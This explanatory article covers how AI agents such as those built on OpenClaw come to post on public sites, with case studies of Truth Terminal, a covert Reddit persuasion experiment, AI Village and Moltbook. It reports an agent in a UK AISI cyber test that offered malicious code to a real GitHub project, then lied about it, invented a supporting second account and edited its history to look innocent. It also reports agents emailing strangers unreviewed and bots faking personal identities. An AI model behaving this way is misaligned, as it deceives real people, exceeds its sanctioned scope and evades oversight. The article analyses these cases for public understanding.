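# AI agents posting on public online platforms, and how to interpret what they write

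## How does an AI agent come to post on a public site?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses and carries out actions, such as reading a page or publishing a post, to achieve a goal. In 2026 agents write on forums, social networks, code-hosting sites and wikis, often under their own account names. Some of their posts follow a direct order from the operator, the person or organisation that sets up and runs the agent and can instruct or stop it. Agents publish other posts with nobody watching. A reader who sees only the finished text usually cannot tell which happened, so an angry post can be evidence of how the model behaves or of an operator ordering it as a joke.

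Automated posting is much older than language models. A scripted bot that posts the weather forecast on a social network each morning follows rules its programmer wrote in advance, including the sentence template, so readers have no reason to wonder what the bot meant. A chatbot can write about almost anything, but its model runs only when a person types something, and the answer stays in the chat window unless that person copies it elsewhere.

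An agent combines a chatbot's open-ended language with a scripted bot's access to other people's websites. The agent framework joins the two. It is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a schedule. Some of the model's output consists of commands, such as to fetch a page or send text to an address. The framework runs each command and feeds the result back to the model, which then produces its next output, and this repeats until there are no more commands. "The model decided to post" can mean only that this loop produced a posting command. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) similarly uses "intention" for any impetus to act, while granting that artificial agents may have no true intentions.

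### OpenClaw and its files

Many of the best-known cases involve OpenClaw, a free agent framework by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. A person installs it on a machine they control and talks to it through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. Steinberger wrote the first version as a weekend project in November 2025. By the time he announced the name OpenClaw two months later, it had over 100,000 stars (bookmarks that also signal approval) on the code-hosting site GitHub. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) found from its version history that it had previously been called Warelay, Clawdis, Clawdbot and Moltbot. Writing from January 2026 uses several of these names for the same program.

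OpenClaw sends text to a separate language model that the operator chooses. *Agents Unleashed* lists Anthropic's Claude Opus and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as the defaults, with models from Google, OpenAI and several Chinese developers as alternatives. This choice is the operator's first influence on what the agent writes. An operator can also assign one model to conversation and a cheaper one to scheduled runs, so two posts on the same account may come from different models.

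The model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so text files hold everything that makes an agent seem the same from day to day. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a university research group's guide to the system, calls this a lightweight scaffold that gives a model lasting identity and memory without hard-coding either. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, the files that the framework loads at the start of every session include AGENTS.md (operating instructions), SOUL.md (the agent's persona, tone and limits) and an optional USER.md (the user's preferences and current projects). Dated notes record each day's events, and MEMORY.md holds a curated long-term selection. Another folder holds skill files, which give instructions for particular tasks or sites and often come from the site itself.

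The persona file can have several authors. OpenClaw's default *SOUL.md template* includes the lines "Have opinions" and "You're becoming someone", and ends with an invitation for the agent to revise the file over time, as long as it tells the user. OpenClaw also publishes a prompt for operators who want a sharper character, which instructs the agent to rewrite its own persona with strong opinions and remove any rule that sounds corporate. So when an agent posts something opinionated, its tendency to give opinions may come from OpenClaw, the operator, or the agent's own earlier edits. Readers can't tell which from the post alone.

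### One cycle, from timer to post

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, opened in January 2026. An agent with an account there that spring was first sent to the site by a person. *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) describes how the operator sends the agent a one-line message telling it to read Moltbook's skill file and follow the instructions. The agent registers and returns a link, and the operator claims the account with a public tweet.

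After that, a timer called the heartbeat starts a run every 30 minutes by default, without any new message from the operator. OpenClaw sends the model a fixed instruction, in place of a person's message, to read a checklist called HEARTBEAT.md, follow it strictly, and answer HEARTBEAT_OK if nothing needs attention. OpenClaw discards that answer, so most runs leave no visible trace. The operator can also trigger a heartbeat manually and add a sentence of their own, and any resulting post looks like any other.

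The model's input now contains the persona file and the saved memory. By default, it also contains the operator's running conversation with the agent, because heartbeats run in the agent's main session. OpenClaw estimates that this history can reach about 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). If the operator spent the evening arguing with the agent about consciousness, that argument is in the input when the timer fires. The heartbeat text includes a warning against repeating old tasks from earlier chats, but the warning doesn't cover topics of conversation. Operators can switch to a fresh session for each heartbeat, mostly to save money.

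Next the agent works through its checklist, which includes an entry it added on instructions from Moltbook's skill file. If four or more hours have passed since the last visit, the agent fetches a further instruction file from Moltbook's server and follows it. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) uses this interval of four hours or more to study posting times. The interval comes from the platform's instruction. The framework itself triggers the agent every half hour, and on most of those runs the Moltbook entry is not yet due. Because the agent downloads the instructions afresh each time, whoever controls the server can change what thousands of agents do next without any operator touching a file. Willison worried that this could happen through a dishonest owner or a break-in.

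The agent then requests the forum's recent posts, which also become part of the model's input. Other accounts can influence the agent just by raising a subject. They can also attempt prompt injection, which means placing text where an agent will read it to get the agent to treat it as an instruction.

The model then produces a post, a comment or nothing. The earlier wording of OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* lists tweets and public posts among the things the agent should ask about first. The later *AGENTS.md template* lets the agent freely publish what the user asked for and requires it to ask only before public actions "the user did not request". Under either wording, an agent with unedited files should ask before posting something the user did not request. If it posts without asking, the operator may have waived the requirement. The operator of MJ Rathbun, an agent that published an attack on a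 software maintainer, did so in messages such as "you respond, dont ask me", according to AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The model may also have taken the original order to join the forum as permission for everything it writes there, or it may have failed to follow the rule, which is a written instruction with no technical enforcement.

The agent posts through the site's application programming interface (API), which lets programs interact with the site directly. Where a person would fill in a form and press a button, the program sends a structured request containing the text and a secret key. Moltbook has no visible post button, as DW noted in its explainer, and this added to the impression that only machines could write there. But a person who has the key can send the same request with their own words, and Li describes Moltbook's design as open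 to this.

Finally, the agent updates its memory. It records the time of the visit. Under the earlier default instructions, it also writes down significant events, thoughts and opinions, which it later condenses into the long-term file. So an opinion the model improvised on Monday can reappear on Tuesday as a saved fact about the agent and influence its next post.

The operator may notice none of this. By default, OpenClaw does not deliver the result of a heartbeat to anyone, and its chat window hides the heartbeat prompts, though the full transcript can remain on the operator's machine. An operator who says "I had no idea it was doing that" may well be telling the truth, but checking the claim would require records that the operator holds.

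OpenClaw has since replaced the heartbeat with ordinary scheduled jobs, as its *Heartbeat migration* describes, and the software no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md. New installations keep the same pattern through one job called "Proactive check", which normally runs every 30 minutes.

### Four origins of a post

Suppose this sentence appears on a forum under an agent's name: "Moderators here should stop deleting old threads, because other agents still need them." It could have got there in four ways.

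An operator annoyed with a site's moderators may type a post and send it with the agent's key. This is a *human-written post*, which appears under the agent's name even though a person wrote it.

A *prompted post* is one that an agent wrote because a person told it to post or told it what to say. For example, the operator might message the agent "complain about the deleted threads" and let the model choose the wording. A post also qualifies if the operator only said "go and post something".

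In a *scaffolded post*, nobody gave the agent an order that day, but the persona file, the skill file or the platform suggested the subject or form, and the model supplied the details. For example, the forum's skill file might invite agents to propose a new rule on every visit, or the persona file might include a line about standing up for other agents.

The complaint would be an *agent-initiated post* if the operator had asked the agent to collect reports of a printer fault, and the agent posted the complaint when the old threads it was reading disappeared. No person would have ordered, worded or reviewed the post, and its subject would not have come from any instruction.

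Every condition in that last definition requires something to be absent. To show that a post was agent-initiated, an investigator needs the persona file as it stood on the day of the post, the skill files, the platform's instructions and the operator's messages, and has to find nothing relevant in any of them. Showing that a post was human-written may take only one log entry. "The agent did it by itself" is therefore the hardest of the four claims to support, but it is also the one readers most readily assume.

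These categories also overlap. Long before the attack, MJ Rathbun's operator had told the agent to blog frequently about its work. The operator asked for posts but left the agent to choose their subjects, so a given blog entry falls somewhere between a prompted post and an agent-initiated one. In such cases, describing what the person supplied is more useful than insisting on a label.

### What "autonomous" can mean

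The printer agent also shows why "was it autonomous?" is a poor question. It combines at least five questions: who started the action, who chose the content, who set the goal, who reviewed the result before it went out, and what the agent does when something obstructs it. In the example, a timer started the run, the model chose the content, the operator set the goal, and nobody reviewed the result. People who agree on these facts can still disagree about whether the agent was autonomous, because one may say no since the operator set the goal, while another may say yes since nobody reviewed the result.

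Researchers use "autonomous" for different items on this list. Li classes a Moltbook account as autonomous based on how regularly it posts, which is evidence about who started the action. It doesn't show who decided the content, since, as Li acknowledges, an operator can have an agent post advertisements on a perfectly regular schedule.

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent "is designed to operate without user involvement", and they rank agents by the role left to the user. At level 1 the user is an "operator", here meaning someone who steers throughout. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and the work; at level 3, a consultant, whom the agent asks for preferences; at level 4, an approver; and at level 5, an observer, who can only monitor. They illustrate the levels with a user who wants to understand the economic impact of generative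 AI in the United States, keeping the model, tools and request the same and changing only how the user and agent work together. At level 1 the agent suggests search terms while the user does the research. At level 3 the agent draws up the plan, and the user can comment on it or pause the work but cannot take over.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" argues that autonomy is a design decision, which developers can make separately from what the agent is able to do. It also distinguishes autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs unattended all day has low agency and high autonomy. An agent that has many tools but stops to ask for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

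An older scale, published by Morris and colleagues in 2023, ties autonomy to capability instead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises it as holding that higher levels of autonomy arrive as systems become more general. The two scales also use the word "consultant" differently: for Morris it is the AI, which acts only when a person calls on it, while for Feng it is the user, and the agent leads. On public posting, OpenClaw's settings support Feng's view, because one sentence in a text file, or one impatient message, can move the same model from asking before each post to not asking at all. Capability still matters indirectly, since an operator has little reason to leave an incapable agent running for a week.

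Works that adopt the same five levels can describe them differently. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses Feng's scale for risk assessment and has the level 4 agent ask the user for approval in specified risk scenarios. In the summary in *Defining AI Agents*, the same agent needs the user only when it meets a blocker it cannot resolve. The difference matters a great deal for a forum post. Under the second description, the agent would post without asking, because posting does not present a blocker. Under the first, it would have to ask if public statements were among the specified risks.

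These scales don't help much in determining who set an agent's goal. The ARC framework traces the tradition back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea equipment, where it was clear who wanted the job done. Feng and colleagues similarly define the user as whoever issues the initial request, so even a level 5 agent is carrying out a request, though the request may come from another AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* repeats the view that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. An OpenClaw agent that runs on a timer with review switched off comes close to level 5, but whether it is a counterexample depends on whether "fully autonomous" means that the agent also chooses its own goal.

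A level also describes how an agent is generally run, not how a particular post was made. An operator who has left an agent alone for a month can still dictate its next post. The questions about starting, content and review therefore need to be answered for each post.

The question about obstruction concerns the agent's conduct more than anyone's input. A site may reject the agent's key, a moderator may remove its post, or a project may decline its code. The agent can then stop, report back, try again or look for another way round, and operators seldom write instructions for the particular case. OpenClaw's defaults give mixed guidance. The earlier persona template includes "Be resourceful before asking" and, a few lines later, "When in doubt, ask before acting externally". MJ Rathbun's persona file kept a version of the first line, dropped the second, and included a new one, "Don't stand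 down."

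## Which agents have posted among people, and how far did people steer them?

Language models were writing to strangers on ordinary websites well before agents had their own forum. In four cases between 2024 and 2026, enough information became public afterwards to answer most of the questions about starting, content, goals, review and obstruction. People checked the text before publication only in the two older cases, but the two newer ones left much better records.

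### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal is a language model with an account on the social network X. DL News reports that Andy Ayrey, a website design consultant, built it and enabled it to post there and on the chat platform Discord. Know Your Meme, a site that catalogues internet jokes, dates Truth Terminal's first posts to June 2024. Ayrey replied to the account that month but did not say he had created it until mid-July.

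The bot's favourite subject was Goatse, an obscene image that people on the early internet used to shock one another. It came up in Infinite Backrooms, another of Ayrey's projects, in which two AI instances talk to each other in an endless loop. DL News reports that Truth Terminal received snippets of their conversation and then posted about Goatse for months. The subject was in the material the model had been given, though a reader might take it for a strange fixation that the model developed alone.

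Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* recounts that on 9 July 2024 the venture capitalist sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to a wallet address the bot had tweeted. The bot also pitched him a token that only people who had engaged with the bot enough could buy. According to The Defiant's *Sentient AI agent funded by Marc Andreessen adopts its own memecoin*, mention of an official token led users to cultivate the bot in the hope of a reward.

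Truth Terminal became famous through a cryptocurrency called GOAT. An anonymous person inspired by the Goatse posts created it on Pump.fun, a site for launching joke coins, and Truth Terminal endorsed it. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* reports that about a week later GOAT had a market value of just under $300 million and the bot's wallet held more than $500,000. The article calls the endorsement an "apparently independent choice". Protos rejects the popular story that the AI created the coin itself.

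How independent the choice was depends on what Ayrey did before each tweet appeared. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* states that the AI writes the tweets and Ayrey approves them. Protos reports that he admitted the bot runs semi-autonomously and often relies on human discretion. That is a little weaker, because "often" means he may have let some tweets through unread. According to IQ.wiki, a cryptocurrency encyclopedia and not a strong source, he emphasised that the bot writes its tweets autonomously. The three statements are compatible if the model wrote the tweets and Ayrey decided which to publish.

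But that arrangement limits what readers can learn about the model from the account. Suppose the model drafts twenty tweets and a person publishes the two funniest. The feed will look odder and more single-minded than the model is, and readers could correct that impression only by seeing the eighteen rejected drafts. Strangers also influenced the drafts. Blockworks describes hundreds of people promoting their own tokens to the bot for months before it endorsed one.

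IQ.wiki reports that on 21 October 2024 Ayrey disclosed holding 1.25 million GOAT tokens, and said that they were gifts, that he had not traded them, and that he considered trading on his inside knowledge wrong. Even if he acted honestly, he had the final say over the account's posts and stood to gain from a coin they promoted, while The Defiant's headline called the account a "sentient AI agent".

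### The experiment on r/changemyview

Unlike Truth Terminal's followers, the members of r/changemyview did not know that they were reading a bot. In this section of the discussion site Reddit, which has about 3.8 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. From November 2024 to March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich posted AI-generated replies there from dozens of accounts to measure whether the replies could change people's minds, as Willison explains in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*.

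404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the bots posted "more than a thousand comments". The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* gives more than 1,700, drawing on the moderators and a draft paper that 404 Media obtained. The figures are consistent, and the larger one is more specific.

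In many of the comments, the bots gave themselves false biographies. They posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. People on the forum argue partly from experience, so such claims help persuade readers. Readers were therefore misled about whether a person had written the comments and whether the writer had lived through the experiences behind the argument.

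The researchers read these comments before they were posted. Willison quotes them as saying they did this "to ensure no harmful or unethical content was published". 404 Media reported that the bots generated the identities, so the model may have invented some of the details. Even so, a person approved each comment written as an invented survivor or counsellor. The press called the accounts "bots", but the researchers ran something closer to a supervised writing system than to an agent choosing its own actions, so the comments count as prompted posts.

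The moderators learned of the study afterwards, when the researchers contacted them as "part of a disclosure step" (quoted in Ho, 2025). In an email that appears in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, the researchers acknowledged breaking the community's rule against AI-generated comments and apologised, but maintained that the subject was important enough to justify it.

The moderators told members about the study on 26 April 2025. They called it "psychological manipulation", according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. Ho reports that Reddit described it as "improper and highly unethical", and 404 Media adds that the company was making formal legal demands against the researchers. The university stood by its approval of the study but indicated that the principal investigator had received a warning, according to Retraction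 Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

All of this was rightly directed at the researchers. The comments are evidence that a model can write as an invented survivor when people set it up to persuade, but they provide very little evidence about whether a model would invent one without that setup.

### AI Village

AI Village, a project of the nonprofit Sage, removes the human check. It began in April 2025 with four agents, a group chat and the goal of raising as much money for charity as possible. The organisers run the agents for hours a day, change the goal from time to time and publish replays. Each agent has a Google Workspace account, which gives it an email address. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator, says the accounts are there to show how well agents perform real-world tasks such as running a merchandise store.

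On 25 December 2025, the agents in AI Village had the goal "Do random acts of kindness." Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, received an email thanking him for four decades of work in computing. The signature read "Claude Opus 4.5" and named AI Village. Below it was a notice that he was interacting with an AI system whose conversations appear publicly online by default. Pike posted the email on the social network Bluesky with a furious reply.

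The replay page loads the agents' records into the visitor's browser, and an outsider used them to reconstruct how the agent emailed Pike (Willison, 2025, *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*). At 18:37 UTC the agent reported that it had found Pike's address through his public code contributions and typed it into a new message. Its session then ended. It typed a subject line in the next session and six paragraphs of text in the one after that. At 18:43 it reported clicking "send" and checking that the number of messages in its sent folder had risen from 58 to 59.

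Emailing Pike was the agent's third act of kindness that morning, after emails to the language designers Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, and the agent was already considering candidates for a fourth. Nothing in the sequence that Willison published comes from an organiser. People supplied the goal and the mailbox, while the agent chose to use email, picked the recipients and wrote the text. The agent had considerable discretion, but the emails do not count as agent-initiated because the organisers chose the theme of kindness.

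GPT-5.2, a model from a different company working under the same goal, also sent a thank-you note to The Carpentries, a nonprofit that teaches research computing. The emails are therefore not good evidence of something peculiar to Claude. An open-ended goal and a mailbox may be enough to produce such notes, but the agents also share a group chat, so one could have picked up the idea from another.

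AI Village had already reported the month before, in a post of 21 November that Willison quotes, that four Claude models had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most contained factual errors, and the agents had made up most of the addresses. Willison thinks the organisers focused on errors when the real fault was letting software email strangers without human review. He also objects to the signature. Some readers were angry with Anthropic, which develops Claude but had no part in the experiment. A message can therefore disclose plainly that an AI wrote it and still leave people blaming the wrong organisation.

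After the complaints, Binksmith said that the team had told the agents not to send unsolicited email, both in their prompt and in messages. He conceded that the team probably should have done so earlier. Willison at first thought that disabling the email accounts would be better, but then realised that an agent with free use of a browser could register for webmail elsewhere, so some instruction would be necessary anyway.

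According to AI Village's summary of the episode, quoted in It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious Over This Appreciation Email*, the agents sent "hundreds of unsolicited emails", the programmers Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum complained, and the agents "pivoted" to designing consent-based frameworks and a prototype platform that people could opt into. Someone who read only this summary would conclude that the agents had learned from criticism. Binksmith's statement offers a more ordinary explanation, that the organisers told them to stop. The timestamps of the new instruction and of the agents' change of plan would show how much each explanation accounts for.

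### The UK AI Security Institute's runs of July 2026

AI Village's agents identified themselves as AIs, but in July 2026 an agent under test by the British government posed as several different people, though nobody had asked it to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was running the test as part of its work evaluating what advanced models can do, including in cyberattacks. Agents had to solve a security challenge inside a simulated network. AISI left them connected to the open internet so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full ability.

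AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the intended scope. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also gives nine runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions, both in one of its 35 runs. The five other models took none in their 44 runs. AISI cautions against treating the 19 actions as separate incidents, since most belonged to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

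That agent mistook an unrelated open-source project on GitHub for part of the exercise and proposed a change that contained malicious code. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to contribute to, noticed the code and posted a public warning. The agent replied that the change was harmless, then used a second account to pose as an unconnected user and agree. AISI adds that the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look innocent and contacted real people under invented identities. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

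Demir didn't know he was arguing with software. "I actually thought it was a human because it was clearly lying to me," he told Reuters, whose report appears in NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*. Readers of Truth Terminal tended to overestimate the machine's role in the posts, but Demir made the opposite error by following a sensible-looking rule of thumb that lying is a sign of a human.

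One agent also left public notes on GitHub, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. The notes were meant to help solve AISI's exercise, though out of context they might look like machines organising for purposes of their own.

#### Where the deception came from

AISI's staff started the runs and set the goal. They never told the agent to deceive anyone, but they didn't forbid it either, because they thought models with alignment training wouldn't need such instructions. In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt implied that no solution existed within the rules, which may have pushed the agent towards more extreme methods. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, since agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed.

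Nobody reviewed the messages before they went out. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation live, and learned of the problem on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual network traffic. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. Willison (2026) writes in *Incident Report* that it is "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. That is a fair criticism of the setup. The setup explains how the agent could reach GitHub, but the idea of a fake second reviewer still had to come from the model.

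The model explicitly planned to mislead readers of the thread. Willison reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical paper that includes a summary of the model's reasoning, which gives its aim as making the second account's support look independent. It is harder to tell whether the model thought those readers were real people or treated the situation as a simulation in which it was playing a part. In August, AISI called its evidence on this mixed.

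In tests, Anthropic replayed the incident from its transcript. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays from a particular point, against 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. When the researchers edited the model's notes to warn, before the attack began, that its actions could harm real people, the rate fell to 13 per cent, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2 per cent of replays, and in 5 per cent when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real.

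Anthropic calls this "momentum". After several steps, the model treated the plan as already justified in its own progress notes, and later signs of harm made little difference. Kumari reports that AISI (2026) likewise found, in a separate investigation, that the model often acknowledged the risk and carried on, and that it frequently described real targets as simulated in its reasoning.

Telling the model halfway through that this was not a test barely helped, which is evidence against the simple excuse that it thought it was all a test. An early warning prevented most of the attacks, so the results also count against the idea that it was indifferent to real people from the start. The percentages apply only to replays from chosen points in one bad transcript and don't show how often Mythos 5 would do this in ordinary work.

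Infobae reports that Anthropic described the deception as a severe form of dishonesty that it had not seen in any internal evaluation, and said that the model was pursuing its assigned task throughout and had no goals of its own. The two statements are consistent, because people gave the agent its task and it chose how to pursue it with very little human input.

### The four cases compared

| Question | Truth Terminal | r/changemyview | AI Village | AISI runs |
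|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who started the action? | Ayrey set up the account and released its tweets | The researchers | The organisers started the agents; the agent decided to send email | AISI started the runs; the agent decided to contact people |
| Who chose the content? | The model, from material it had received; Ayrey selected | The model, within the researchers' design | The agent | The agent |
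| Who set the goal? | Ayrey, as the bot's creator; no specific task reported | The researchers | The organisers, in one broad sentence | AISI, as a precise technical task |
| Who reviewed the text first? | Ayrey, for at least many of the tweets | The researchers | Nobody | Nobody |
| What happened at an obstacle? | No clear example | The researchers knowingly broke the forum's rule | The agent resumed after interrupted sessions; the organisers told it to stop after complaints | The agent denied the accusation and invented supporters |

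"An AI posted this" is true in all four columns, but it would mislead readers in a different way in each. For a Truth Terminal tweet, it leaves out that a person chose the tweet for publication, which makes the tweet weak evidence of what the model usually writes. For a comment on r/changemyview, it makes a research team's decision sound like the AI's own. The email to Pike is better evidence about a model, because the agent chose him and wrote to him unsupervised, but it was following an instruction to be kind to somebody.

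The sentence is almost entirely accurate about who wrote the comments Demir read and who decided to publish them. MJ Rathbun's persona file at least included an instruction not to stand down, whereas AISI reports no instruction that called for fake supporters. Of the four cases, those comments are therefore the best evidence of what a model may do unprompted when someone gets in its way. AISI, which ran the agent, had not anticipated unsanctioned activity of this extent or severity.

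## Who was behind the accounts on Moltbook?

Each of those four cases had a known person or team behind it. On Moltbook, where the rules let only AI agents post, comment and vote, the agents had thousands of operators, most of them unknown to readers.

### From launch to sale

Matt Schlicht, a technologist living in a small town south of Los Angeles, launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026, according to *Meet Matt Schlicht, the man behind AI's latest Pandora's box* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He had wanted his own agent to do more than answer emails. NPR's *Moltbook is the newest social media platform* reports that he and the agent created a place where bots could spend "SPARE TIME with their own kind." Schlicht later said he hadn't written any of the code himself. The site resembles Reddit, with topic groups called submolts, and people may read but not take part.

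Li reports that Moltbook had more than 150,000 registered agents within 72 hours and nearly 43,000 posts a day by 31 January. On 1 February, Semafor's *AI agents are talking to one another on their own platform* (2026) wrote of "tens of thousands" of agents, while the site itself claimed about 1.5 million. Screenshots of agents founding a religion or plotting against humans spread widely, and Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity."

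A cryptocurrency token called MOLT launched alongside the forum and rose by more than 1,800 per cent within 24 hours. The rise accelerated after Marc Andreessen, the investor who had sent bitcoin to Truth Terminal, followed Moltbook's account on social media. Anyone holding the token had a financial reason to make the forum look as uncanny as possible.

On 31 January 404 Media reported that an open database let anyone take control of Moltbook's agents and post as them. Moltbook went offline, cancelled every agent's secret key, and restarted on 3 February. Li gives two dates for the start of the closure. The date in the introduction, 1 February, fits Li's figure of about 44 hours, but the time in the methods section, 17:35 UTC on 31 January, would make the closure about 68 hours long. The later date fits better with *Hacking Moltbook*, in which the cloud security company Wiz describes editing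 a live post in the early hours of 1 February. Li's data also include 101 comments dated 2 February, so the site may not have been completely closed.

Meta confirmed on 10 March that it had bought Moltbook for an undisclosed price. Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI research division. By then the site claimed roughly 2.8 million registered agents, around 2 million posts and over 13 million comments, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'*.

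Li's February claim that Moltbook "had largely wound down by February 6" was premature. On 6 June the site claimed 2,895,874 registered agents, only slightly more than in March, but the agents already there had kept writing. The 7 October revision of *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analyses over 4 million posts and 19 million comments.

### Eighty-eight accounts per owner

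Moltbook stored its data with Supabase, a database service, and the code the site sent to visitors' browsers contained a key to the database. This is normal with Supabase, and safe as long as the database has rules limiting which records the key's holder can see. Moltbook had no such rules, so the key gave full access to the database. Jameson O'Reilly, a security researcher, found the same flaw independently of Wiz and told 404 Media that the agents' secret keys and owner relationships were "sitting there completely unprotected". According to Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents*, 404 Media checked the database and confirmed that the agents' keys were accessible.

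Before Moltbook closed the last of its security holes on 1 February, Wiz saw about 1.5 million agent keys and a table of only about 17,000 owners. That is roughly 88 agents per owner, and Wiz concluded that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots."

The figures show that Moltbook never had 1.5 million independent participants. But 88 accounts per owner is an average, which a few very large operators can distort. It would be the same if 16,999 owners had one account each and the last owner had the remaining 1.48 million. There seems to have been at least one very large operator. Афиша Daily's *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов* reports that Gal Nagli, who led the Wiz research, said on X that he had registered 500,000 accounts using a single OpenClaw agent. If those accounts were still in the total, one person had created a third of it, and without them the average falls to about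 59.

The average is also accurate only if every account has an owner. On Moltbook, an agent registers before a person claims it, so the total includes any accounts that nobody has claimed. In June the site described 206,839 of its agents as "human-verified", about 7 per cent of those registered. If the share was similar in January, the 17,000 owners had about six agents each.

An owner in the table isn't necessarily a separate person, either. Of the 18,651 X accounts that Li identified as owning agents, 30.9 per cent had no followers. Li labels these "burner" accounts, which suggests that people made them just to claim agents. Some probably did, but others of these accounts may belong to people who only read X. To the extent that people used spare accounts, the owner count overstates how many people were involved.

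The database gives a rough idea of how many operators there were, but it doesn't show who wrote a particular post. An owner might dictate every word of a single agent's posts or leave 500 agents running unattended on timers.

### Registered, active and regular accounts

Published account totals for Moltbook differ by a factor of more than a hundred, mostly because they count different things. A *registered* account may never have written anything. An *active* account wrote something during the study period. Garcia and colleagues, *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) and *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) all count roughly this group. A *regularly posting* account wrote often enough to show a pattern over time, which Li sets at five posts or more.

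| Kind of account | Number | Date or period | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered | about 1.5 million | end of January | Moltbook's claim |
| Registered | 2,895,874 | 6 June | Moltbook's claim |
| Registered and "human-verified" | 206,839 | 6 June | Moltbook's claim |
| Active | 27,269 | 9 days | Zhang and colleagues |
| Active | 55,932 | 14 days | Li |
| Active | 47,241 | 23 days | Dube and colleagues |
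| Active | about 185,000 | version of October 2026 | Garcia and colleagues |
| At least five posts | 9,838 | 14 days | Li |

Li's active accounts were less than 4 per cent of the 1.5 million that Moltbook claimed at the time, and fewer than one in five of them posted at least five times. A claim about how "Moltbook's agents" behaved over those two weeks therefore rests on fewer than 10,000 accounts if it needs several posts from each. Dube and colleagues found fewer active agents than Li despite watching for longer, so the two datasets must differ in coverage or in what they count as an agent.

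Four accounts, called EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone, wrote 131,399 comments, or 32.4 per cent of all comments in Li's first period of observation. Nearly all of these appeared on a single day, 5 February. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which Li takes as proof that one person controlled them all. The timing makes a shared script very likely, but it is weaker evidence of a single person. Li also found that the four accounts wrote more varied comments than ordinary accounts did, and ultimately allows for several operators, or for one operation with many different prompts. A further 174,282 comments, 39 per cent of the full collection, have no author name.

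Li also looked for agents with names, such as "MoltBot_1" and "MoltBot_2", that suggested one operator had created them as a batch. Of 22,020 agents in the early data, 31 per cent belonged to a group of three or more with the same base name. This figure probably overstates shared ownership, because the method removes numbers and common endings before it compares names. One of the largest groups has 125 agents called some version of "Gpt", a name that many unrelated operators could have picked.

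Zenity Labs, a security research group, gauged Moltbook's size by publishing links on the forum and recording which agents followed them. According to The Decoder, the researchers described Moltbook as a "relatively small, globally distributed network, likely amplified by automation and multi-account orchestration." That description fits the other counts much better than the number on the home page does.

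### How people could write or steer the posts

Operators could use their agents' keys to post by hand, and Reece Rogers, a journalist at Wired, did so by copying the commands that the site gives to agents. Moltbook added a check in February to keep people out, but *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that a person can get past it by hand or with a language model's help.

Before the site closed the holes in its database, strangers could do this too. The database exposed every agent's key, including those of the most popular accounts, and let anyone rewrite existing posts without logging in. Wiz tested this by replacing the title and text of one post with "@galnagli - responsible disclosure test". So a post from Moltbook's first four days may have been written by someone other than the agent or its operator. Wiz reports no case of anyone else tampering with posts, and its findings are a reason for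 caution about early posts, not evidence that any famous one was fake.

Moltbook did not limit how many accounts a person could register in a given time, so a short program could create them in a loop. This doesn't by itself change what any agent writes, but ten accounts that agree with each other on a thread may all belong to the same operator, and a reader has no way to tell.

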